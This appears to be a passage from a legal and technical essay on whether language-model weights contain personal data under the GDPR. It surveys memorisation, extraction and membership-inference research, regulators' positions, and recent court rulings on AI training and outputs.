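Staufer studied facts rather than exact wording. He took 200 people from Wikidata, a public database, half of them well known online, and checked five facts about each, such as occupation and place of birth. For each fact, he compared the probability of the true answer with that of 100 false ones, correcting for the model's predictions about "this person" and about people with similar-looking names. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true answer first 39 percent of the time for the well-known people and 22 percent for the others. Results varied across the 15 models. The largest did not always get the most facts right, but they generally had stronger associations for the facts they did get right.

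Everyone in Wikidata has at least some public profile, but Staufer and Morehouse (2026) also tested ordinary people in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* They first tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names, and the answers were generally much more consistent for the famous people. Consistent answers were not always accurate, since several models kept returning the same default, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness. Then 303 residents of EU countries entered their own names and rated 45 percent of GPT-4o's top answers about them as correct. Accuracy was highest for sex or gender (94 percent), sexual orientation (83 percent) and native language (78 percent), and lowest for height, date of birth and weight.

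Most of this looks like inference. A first name usually reveals gender, and a model that assumes everyone is heterosexual will be right most of the time. Accuracy was 50 percent among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28 percent among those who did not. Staufer and Morehouse reply that GPT-4o also did fairly well on less common traits, such as blue eyes, which it would have missed by always guessing the most common answer. But their tool's prompts included the first two letters of each participant's true answer among random pairs of letters, so the prompts for blue-eyed participants contained a considerable hint, "bl".

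Accuracy was 61 percent for details that participants had seen or posted online and 32 percent for the rest, which does suggest memorisation. The comparison is imperfect, because people may be more likely to post details that are easy to guess. Dates of birth are better evidence, because they are hard to guess from a name. The larger models reproduced them well for famous people, but GPT-4o did badly on those of ordinary participants. For somebody with Anna Berger's small public profile, the model probably guesses well from her name and has memorised little about her, but nobody can assume this without testing her case.

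### Why a failed query does not clear the model

A model may fail to reproduce a fact it has memorised because the tester used the wrong prompt. Staufer counted a fact as memorised only if the model ranked it first in all eleven wordings of the question. When he required a first-place ranking in only one wording, the rate for well-known people on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 39 percent to more than 80 percent. Prompt length also affects the result. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

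A model may also hold text that practically no amount of prompting would produce. In their 2026 experiments, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors that the model had not seen. The model gave passages from the unseen books such low probabilities that a training passage with a probability of one in 10²¹ could still stand out as memorised. A 95 percent chance of producing such a passage would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Judged by the comparison with unseen books, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts.

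The gap between those two figures will matter to lawyers, because data that nobody can realistically extract may count as anonymous. The gap also depends on the extraction method. The same researchers report that another way of generating text can recover some low-probability passages with roughly as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts, so a passage that can't realistically be extracted today may become extractable later.

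### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data, without trying to reproduce it. The simplest version computes the model's error on the record and classifies it as training data if the error is below a cutoff, because models tend to predict their training text more accurately than other text. Membership inference can detect training records that extraction misses. In some of the small models that Morris and colleagues trained, it identified training records almost perfectly even though extraction recovered none of them.

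The true-positive rate of such a test is the share of training records that it flags as training data, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags. Suppose a test flags 50 of 1,000 training records and 10 of 1,000 others. It is right about only 52 percent of the records, when random guessing would be right about 50 percent, but 50 of the 60 records it flags were in the training data. Researchers therefore measure the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is very low, say 1 percent or less, because an average over all records hides the few that the model clearly exposes.

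These tests are weak on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known tests on models of up to a billion parameters. The test, which requires training many comparison models, worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Morris and colleagues predict that the simple error-based test does no better than chance on the average record once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. An unusual or often repeated record may still stand out.

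*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a deeper problem with positive results. To convince a court, a person must show that the test would rarely be positive if the developer had not used their data. That requires knowing how the same model would score the record if it had been trained without it, and nobody outside the company can retrain a large model to find out. Substituting newer texts is risky, because the test may detect differences in date or subject rather than signs of training.

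Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof instead. A person can plant a random string in their data before publication and later compare its score with the scores of random strings they never published. They can also watermark the data or extract it from the model. Anna Berger is unlikely to have planned for either of the first two when someone put her name on a web page, and her six-token sentence is too short for extraction to prove that the model was trained on it. Unless the developer searches its training files for her, she may have no sound way to prove that it used the page.

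## Whether model weights are personal data

Even if Anna Berger could prove that a developer had trained on her page, she would still have to show that Article 17 applies to the model. The right to erasure covers only personal data. If the weights contain none, the developer can delete her page from the training files, delete any logs that mention her and keep using the same model, because Article 17 would not require unlearning.

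Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that if weights are personal data, storing, sharing, downloading or fine-tuning a model also needs a legal basis. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), even an unlawfully trained model may stay in use if its developer has truly anonymised it, because the GDPR does not then apply to its operation and the earlier breach should not affect that operation.

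Information is personal data under the GDPR if it relates to a person and that person is identified or identifiable by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Those who say that model weights are not personal data have relied on both conditions.

### Hamburg's argument and the replies

The best-known argument that language models store no personal data is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection in Germany. According to the paper, people can still request access, correction or erasure, but only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

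The authority's argument starts with tokens. A tokeniser splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The same "M" and "ogen" appear in an unrelated sentence about whether a language model is "personenbezogen" ("personal"). The model has learned that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, as in "Mühe" ("effort"). The authority treats this as a fact about German and holds that the model does not store the name "Mia Müller" anywhere.

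One could say much the same of a text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as ten characters that also appear in other text. The information lies in their order. Similarly, Nolte and colleagues point out that photographs and audio recordings are personal data although nobody can recognize a person by reading the raw file. The EDPB agrees that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

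The example is also badly chosen, because whether "ller" follows "Mü" shows only how the model spells a common surname. An erasure request is about the information the model associates with the name. For Anna Berger, it matters whether "Graz" is much more likely after "Anna Berger lives in" than after the same words with another woman's name.

The authority is more convincing when it rejects the comparison between weights and an encrypted file. The right key recovers the complete original from an encrypted file, but no key recovers the complete training data from weights. The storage limits that Morris and colleagues measured confirm this, but the GDPR protects any information about a person, not only complete copies.

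Nolte and colleagues prefer to compare model weights with pseudonymised data, a comparison they take from Veale, Binns and Edwards. In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that some trained models may count as personal data because attacks on them can reveal information about the people in their training data. Nobody can attribute pseudonymised data to a person without additional information, such as a list that matches codes to names. A user who types "Anna Berger" into a model arguably supplies that information. The comparison is loose, because nobody built the weights as a coded record of her, but it explains how numbers that mean nothing on their own could still be personal data.

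The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and coded advertising preferences as personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argues that each of these serves to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, while a fragment such as "ller" does not. The Commissioner concludes that model weights do not "relate" to anybody, so it is irrelevant how easily someone could extract information from them.

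This adds a requirement that is not in the definition of personal data. In *Nowak*, the exam case, the court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. It did not require that anyone had designed the information to point to that person. The authority also considers tokens and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) separately. The claim is that the weights together may contain information about Mia Müller, which a user can obtain by entering her name, not that the token "ller" is itself personal data.

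Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in October 2023, in guidance for public bodies, which the Hamburg authority cites. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures, even though writing it involved processing personal data.

For some models this is right. A formula that predicts house prices from floor area and postcode, fitted to a million sales, may hardly change if one sale is left out. But aggregate figures can also reveal information about individuals. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, gives an example. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers, and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out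 that the sixth earns €70,000. Unlike readers of a report, users of a language model can also query it with a person's name, a difference that Nolte and colleagues stress.

The Hamburg authority also argues that a model generates every answer afresh, so a true statement may match the training data by coincidence. Experiments by Luo and colleagues on email addresses support this. The possibility of coincidence is a good reason to doubt a particular extraction, but it cannot show that models never memorise personal data.

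Nolte and colleagues tried to show directly that model weights store information by editing GPT-J 6B, an open model, to give the American president's surname as "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edit worked for the original prompt and left an answer about the Eiffel Tower unchanged, but the model still answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in different words. The experiment weakens the authority's claim that nobody can adjust specific information in a model without risking its overall performance. It is weaker evidence about ordinary people, whose names do not appear on thousands of pages.

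The authority's remaining argument is that extraction often fails the test set in *Breyer* (2016), a case about IP addresses. The Court of Justice held that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction takes expertise that ordinary users lack, and attackers can verify their results only against training data that developers rarely publish. The $200 that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent on extracting text from ChatGPT paid for the queries, but not for the researchers' time or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Getting round a chatbot's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

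These points are somewhat persuasive when a stranger attacks a well-protected chatbot. They are much less persuasive for the developer, which has the training data and full access to the weights, and commits no crime by testing its own model. The GDPR takes into account the controller's means of identifying people as well as other people's. Someone who downloads open weights does not have to get around a chatbot's safeguards either, and the EDPB notes that users can obtain personal data from a model by accident.

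Extraction is also likely to become easier. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money needed for re-identification. It takes even unlawful means into account if there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use them.

The Hamburg data protection authority's advice fits poorly with its theory. The authority tells companies that run a model to install filters against the extraction of personal data, but it doubts in a footnote that the extracted records would be personal data.

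### The EDPB's test for anonymity

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In December the EDPB answered no and said that authorities must assess each model separately. National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, so it is now hard for a regulator to defend a general exemption like Hamburg's, although courts remain free to disagree with the EDPB.

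The EDPB considers some models personal data by design. Its examples are a voice generator fine-tuned to mimic one person, and a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. An authority may accept such a model as anonymous only if, for any person whose data the developer used in training, both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

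- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, including by methods based on probabilities
- that someone could obtain the data through queries, intentionally or not

The assessment covers all the means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should consider the training data and method, who has access to the model, what else an attacker may know, and how technology is developing. An internal model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one anybody can download, but authorities should also allow for unintended access, for example after a leak.

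The condition about direct extraction can cover data that a chatbot would hardly ever produce. Suppose a model completes "Anna Berger lives in" with "Graz" only once in 500 attempts, because it usually continues with "a small flat" or "the country". Someone with access to the probabilities can still compare "Graz" with other Austrian towns, much as Staufer compared true and false facts from Wikidata, and may find that "Graz" scores far higher.

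The EDPB did not put a number on "insignificant", and the words "for any data subject" are open to interpretation. Suppose a developer has trained a model on data about ten million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being identified. On average, ten people would be identified. The model might pass if the test concerns each person's risk, but not if it concerns the risk that anyone is identified.

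The 2026 draft supports the first reading, because it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every individual in a dataset. It gives the example of an attacker who infers every employee's salary but gets only one right with any confidence, and cannot tell whose. The EDPB does not consider this an effective way of identifying anyone. However, an average can hide large differences between people. If the ten exposed people are those whose names appear on hundreds of pages, their risk is much higher than one in a million, and the model fails the requirement because of them.

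Large general-purpose chatbots will probably fail the test anyway, because they answer questions about politicians and athletes from memory, and their developers want them to. Nolte and colleagues call the test "a very high bar to clear". The 2026 draft also counts a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data as personal data as a whole unless the holder treats the parts separately, which is hardly possible with weights.

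Even if a model is personal data, Anna Berger can demand the erasure only of data about herself. The model may qualify because it has memorised Max Schrems's date of birth and still hold nothing about her. The debate about the status of models tends to obscure this. A ruling that a model is not anonymous would bring it under the GDPR, but she and the developer could still disagree about whether it contains her address.

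The burden of proof favours the person requesting erasure, at least on whether the model is anonymous. If an authority cannot confirm anonymity from the developer's evidence, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### France's method for classifying a model

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in guidance it published in July 2025. A developer starts by checking whether its training data included personal data. If it did, the developer looks for signs that the model may have memorised some of it:

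- rare or duplicated records in the training data
- many parameters relative to the amount of data
- overfitting, which means that the model performs much better on its training data than on new data
- no privacy protection during training
- a purpose that involves producing content similar to the training data
- successful attacks on similar models

If these signs don't settle whether the model is anonymous, the developer attacks its own model to measure how much personal data it can recover. It should document the result even if it concludes that the model is anonymous, because the CNIL may ask to see the analysis. A large language model shows several of these signs, so its developer can rarely skip the attacks.

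The CNIL also distinguishes between a model and the product that contains it. Even if the model is not anonymous, a company may be able to treat the product as outside the GDPR if users have no direct access to the model and safeguards such as output filters make the likelihood of extracting personal data insignificant. The company should confirm this by testing the product with attacks. A good filter could therefore change the legal status of a chatbot without changing the status of the weights for whoever holds them.

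### When the answer depends on the holder

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice considered how the same data can be personal for one holder but not another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

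The court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could match the codes to the names. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte could reasonably identify who wrote them. The SRB still had to inform people about the recipients of their data, because the court judged that duty from the SRB's own perspective at the time of collection.

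The EDPB's 2026 draft builds on this ruling. A company that wants to anonymise data can examine the abilities of each relevant holder, or it can take a simpler and more cautious route and ignore the differences between them. Either way, it tests the data against three criteria:

| Criterion | The data passes if |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | it contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person |
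| No Linkage | nobody can match its records to other data about the same people |
| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from it |

Data that passes all three is anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

No Record Isolation and No Linkage were written with tables in mind, and weights have no rows. No Inference matters most for a model, and the EDPB expressly counts conclusions that someone draws by prompting as inferences. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful only if it can affect that person's rights and interests and depends on the data under test rather than on general knowledge. For example, someone could guess from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a person called Connor likes green. The guess is personal data about Connor, but that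 doesn't make the statement personal data.

It is hard to trace how a large model arrives at a conclusion. For opaque systems, the EDPB suggests a comparison. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's records, and A the process that turns a dataset into the data under test, which here would be training. The tester checks whether the conclusion follows equally well from both results:

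A(D), the model trained with her records, against A(D′), the model trained without them

Suppose that, after "Anna Berger lives in", the model trained with her records, A(D), gives "Graz" a probability of 30 percent, and the model trained without them, A(D′), gives it 3 percent, roughly the city's share of Austria's population. The difference comes from her records, so A(D) relates to her. If both models give a 97 percent probability that she speaks German, that prediction comes from data about other people with similar names.

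A(D′) is a model retrained without the person's data, which is also the standard by which Cao and Yang judged unlearning. The same comparison can therefore show whether a model holds someone's data and whether a developer has removed it. It is equally expensive in both cases. A developer that could afford to train A(D′) for every request could deploy it and would not need approximate unlearning. If neither tracing nor comparison is possible, the EDPB lets the developer argue that general knowledge would have been enough to reach the conclusion.

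The draft still leaves open whether anonymising data counts as erasing it, because it gives no guidance on provisions that may require erasing the original data.

### One model, two companies

Suppose a software firm obtains 50,000 letters from an energy supplier's customers and trains a small model to draft replies to complaints. Before training, the firm replaces each customer's name with a number and keeps the list matching names to numbers. The model memorises one sentence about Anna Berger, who is customer 4417: "Customer 4417 cannot pay her bill because she lost her job in March." The firm later sells a copy of the weights to a furniture retailer that has no connection with the energy supplier.

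The software firm can extract the sentence and look up the customer number, so the model is personal data in its hands. The retailer can extract the same sentence but has no list to match the number against, and thousands of people lost their jobs in March, so that detail alone does not identify the customer. If the retailer has no realistic way of finding out who customer 4417 is, and the model has memorised nothing more revealing, the retailer's copy may be anonymous.

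The copy could easily become personal data for the retailer, though. If the retailer ran the model on the software firm's behalf, the firm's perspective would determine whether the copy was personal data for both companies. If the sentence also named Anna Berger's village and former employer, a local employee might recognise her. The same could happen if the retailer was likely to pass the model on to someone who could identify her, or if the list leaked. A contractual promise by the retailer not to identify anyone would help only a little, because the EDPB does not treat such a promise as a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures.

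If Anna Berger has a ground for erasure, her request covers the software firm's copy, but the retailer may be free to keep its own. It is unclear whether Article 19 requires the firm to tell the retailer about the erasure. *EDPS v SRB* suggests that it does, since the court judged the sender's duty from the sender's perspective. However, that case concerned only the duty to inform people when collecting their data.

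Few chatbots resemble this example. Developers train chatbots mostly on web pages that contain real names, and a user who asks about Anna Berger already knows whom the answer concerns. For such models, the relative approach will mainly help business customers that use the model through a service that reliably prevents extraction, and will rarely help the developer.

### The attempt to change the definition

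In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the relative approach to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. It also would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. This last point went further than the Court of Justice, which considers whether an organisation is likely to pass the data to someone with the means to identify the person.

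The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion which, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not". They also opposed letting the Commission decide by implementing act (a kind of secondary legislation) when pseudonymised data stops being personal, because this would determine the reach of the whole law. White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

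In their October position, the member states sided with the regulators on the definition but also asked for new rules on pseudonymisation. A working paper of the Council of the EU describes a new Article 29a, which would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's recitals into its articles. The EDPB would also be asked for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council intends these rules to make AI training easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

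Critics on the other side think the Council has conceded too much to the regulators. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) objected that an earlier stage of the Council's work gave more interpretive power to the authorities whose strict readings had made reform necessary. He is right that an EDPB opinion would carry more weight under such a rule, but the EDPB would still have to follow the Court of Justice, which has rejected the idea that coded data is personal data for everyone.

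The European Parliament could reopen the question. According to noyb's *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy*, MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, some of which would narrow the scope of protection. Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations with the Council can begin, so the original definition still applies as of December 2026. Even the Commission's version would have done little for a developer that holds both the weights and the training files, because the developer could often identify the people concerned.

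### California's answer

California has settled by statute much of the dispute between Hamburg and its critics. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". These include compressed files, encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

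This rules out the argument that information stops being personal once training has turned it into numbers. The test is also simpler than the European one, because it depends on what a system can output and sets no threshold of likelihood. Read literally, it could cover a chatbot that would reveal a stranger's address once in a billion attempts, and it might cover one that only guesses correctly without having memorised anything. But because the statute refers to systems, a company could argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter is no longer capable of such output. In Europe, an authority would also consider what someone could extract directly from the weights.

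The broad definition protects Californians less than it appears to, because their right to deletion is much narrower. If Anna Berger lived in California, she would probably have no right to make a developer delete what its model had learned about her from a public web page. She would have a stronger claim if she had told a chatbot about her illness and the company had trained a model on the conversation.

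## Court cases and deletion orders

As of December 2026, no court or supervisory authority in the EU appears to have ruled on whether Article 17 obliges a developer to remove one person's data from a model's weights. There are few final decisions of any kind against generative AI. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, March 2026) counted a single fine, against OpenAI, which a court in Rome had just annulled. That count is open to dispute, because Italy had also fined Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. Neither case was about removing a named person's data from weights.

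Copyright disputes have brought courts closer to the question of whether a model contains its training data, because a judge may have to answer it to decide whether a developer has copied a song or a photograph. Developers argue, much as they do in data protection, that the weights hold only patterns.

### Songs in Munich

GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, and the models gave the tokens of the memorised lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100 percent.

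The Regional Court Munich I largely sided with GEMA on 11 November 2025. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models", as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), and users could obtain them without deceptive prompting. It saw no need to establish in detail how memorisation works. It also considered it irrelevant that a model stores a text as probability values rather than as a plain copy, according to HLC's summary of the decision.

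OpenAI relied on the copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to copies made while assembling the training data, but not to training the model. The court treated both the lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions.

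The Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that developers cannot easily remove training data from a model but still placed that duty on them. The law firm suggests filters, internal guidelines, and licensing or retraining for future versions. A filter would stop the model from outputting the lyrics but leave the copy that the court found in the weights. OpenAI appealed, and HLC's online case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, listed the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court in mid-2026.

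The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model turns short prompts into music. According to the legal news site Conventus Law, Suno had trained on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including six songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA entered the lyrics, a style and the title, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times until the model produced something close to the original music.

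Suno argued that its model's weights could not hold even 1 percent of the training data. The judges replied that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six works, and that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training set. Measurements by Morris and colleagues suggest that this is a sound answer.

Suno also blamed the user for the resemblance. The judges accepted that lyrics influence which syllables fall on the beat, but said the same words would fit different tunes. Since the prompts contained no melody, the original melody could only have come from the model. Repeating a prompt did not push the model towards a result, because the probabilities stayed the same each time, so one matching output per song was enough.

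The court no longer required a complete copy. It compared the model to a JPEG, which can scatter information, and to an MP3, which discards detail listeners can't hear. It separately prohibited the copying inside the model and the copying in its outputs. The court added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Suno can appeal the ruling.

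In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argued that the OpenAI judgment stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by treating memorisation that happens incidentally during training as infringing copying. This objection is serious in copyright law, which has an exception meant for automated analysis. It would matter little in data protection law, where information about a person is personal data whether or not anyone meant to keep it.

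### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom.

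The main remaining claim was about importing the finished model. To win it, Getty had to show that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that it was not an infringing copy. In a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal database, she wrote that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

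This sounds like the Hamburg data protection authority's theory of language models but only weakly supports it. Getty argued that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy, so the judge did not have to weigh evidence that particular photographs could be extracted. Such evidence decided the Munich case. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the London court focused on the data as stored in the model, as tokens and weights, while the Munich court took a broader view of reproduction.

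Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it called the point important and said no court had considered it before, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU's Court of Justice has its first generative AI case in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and mentioned critics worried about the environment, none of which was in the article.

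The company relies on press publishers' special right over the online use of their articles, not on copyright in the articles themselves. In April 2025, a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training on the articles and answering with their content interfere with that right.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training, since there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles and training is not an "online use" of them. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. This is in tension with the Munich court's view that the exception may not apply at all if developers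 can't prevent memorisation. But in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warned that some of his answers to the hypothetical questions were only provisional.

He was stricter about the answers. A chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

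His opinion does not bind the court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. If the judges follow his advice, their ruling will cover what a chatbot may do with a page it has just retrieved, but not what remains in the model's weights.

### What carries over to data protection

The Munich rulings help Anna Berger on one point of fact. A court examined the claim that a model's weights hold only statistical patterns and found that the weights also held particular songs. A data protection court would not have to follow that finding, but a developer could no longer present the claim as self-evident.

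The method of proof carries over badly. A melody is so distinctive that one match rules out chance. A home town is not. Suppose a model has learned nothing about Anna Berger and gives "Graz" a probability of 3 percent after her name, because of the city's size. If her lawyer repeats the prompt 176 times, the chance of getting "Graz" at least once is:

1 − 0.97¹⁷⁶ ≈ 99.5 percent

One correct answer among 176 would prove nothing. She would need to show that the model is far more likely to answer "Graz" for her than for comparable people.

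Copyright and data protection also protect different things. Szpunar stressed that the press publishers' right covers an article's form of expression and leaves the facts free. Data protection covers facts, so "Anna Berger lives in Graz" is personal data in any wording, even though the sentence is too plain to raise a copyright issue. Gemini's dolphin summary departed from the article by adding an invented pool, which helps Google against the publisher. A false statement about a named singer's plans would instead weaken Google's position under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

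The remedies also differ. OpenAI could comply with part of the Munich order by keeping the model off German servers, but that would not exempt it from an erasure request, because whether the GDPR applies does not depend on where the servers are.

American copyright law may move closer to the European test for anonymity. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a work only if someone can extract it in a straightforward way. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. The EDPB also considers how easily someone could obtain the data, although it sets a much lower threshold.

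### False statements about real people

The two complaints by noyb against OpenAI come closest to testing erasure in data protection law, but both are mainly about accuracy. The Irish authority had not decided the Schrems complaint by December 2025.

The March 2025 complaint in Norway is harder for OpenAI to dismiss as a small error. ChatGPT falsely said that a man had committed a double murder and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, but it correctly gave details such as the number and sex of his children and his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the accusation. noyb argued that this was not enough because a company could hide false information from users while still processing it internally. The complaint appears to be undecided.

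Even if an authority sided with noyb, an order to erase the man's data from the model's weights might not address the harm directly. The training data probably contained no claim that he had killed his children. The model probably combined his name with patterns from crime reports about other people, so it might produce a similar story even if it were retrained without any pages about him. An order to correct or block the answer would address the harm directly.

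German courts can already stop a chatbot from giving a false answer without using data protection law. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Such an order concerns what the chatbot publishes, so the court does not have to decide what the model's weights contain.

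### The Italian fine and the Rome judgment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. The authority also objected that OpenAI had failed to notify it of a March 2023 data breach. It ordered a public awareness campaign but did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain the model, so the model's weights would have stayed the same even if the decision had stood.

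OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance. The court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and did not examine the alleged breaches. An early report by Cross-Border Data Forum, published before the court's full reasons, wrongly took the annulment to overturn the substance of the decision.

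The dispute over jurisdiction arose because OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation, which would normally make the Irish regulator the lead authority. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* predicts that the ruling will affect how regulators across Europe handle such cases. Developers and people seeking erasure can't cite either the judgment or the annulled findings as proof that the training was lawful or unlawful.

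### Meta's training data in Cologne

In May 2025 a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Meta planned to start a few days later. The court considered whether the training was lawful.

The court refused on 23 May, after the summary examination usual in urgent cases. It held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and the court saw no less intrusive method that would work as well. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. The company had announced its plans, used only public posts, removed some identifying details, and let people object or make their posts private before training began.

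Sensitive data, such as information about health, posed a harder problem. The GDPR prohibits processing it unless a specific exception applies, and a user's post may describe another person's illness. Following the search engine cases, the Cologne court held that the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. That may work while the post is still in a training file. But because the court's reasoning relies so heavily on the request, a developer should also be able to answer someone who asks after training has finished, and the ruling includes no guidance on how to do so.

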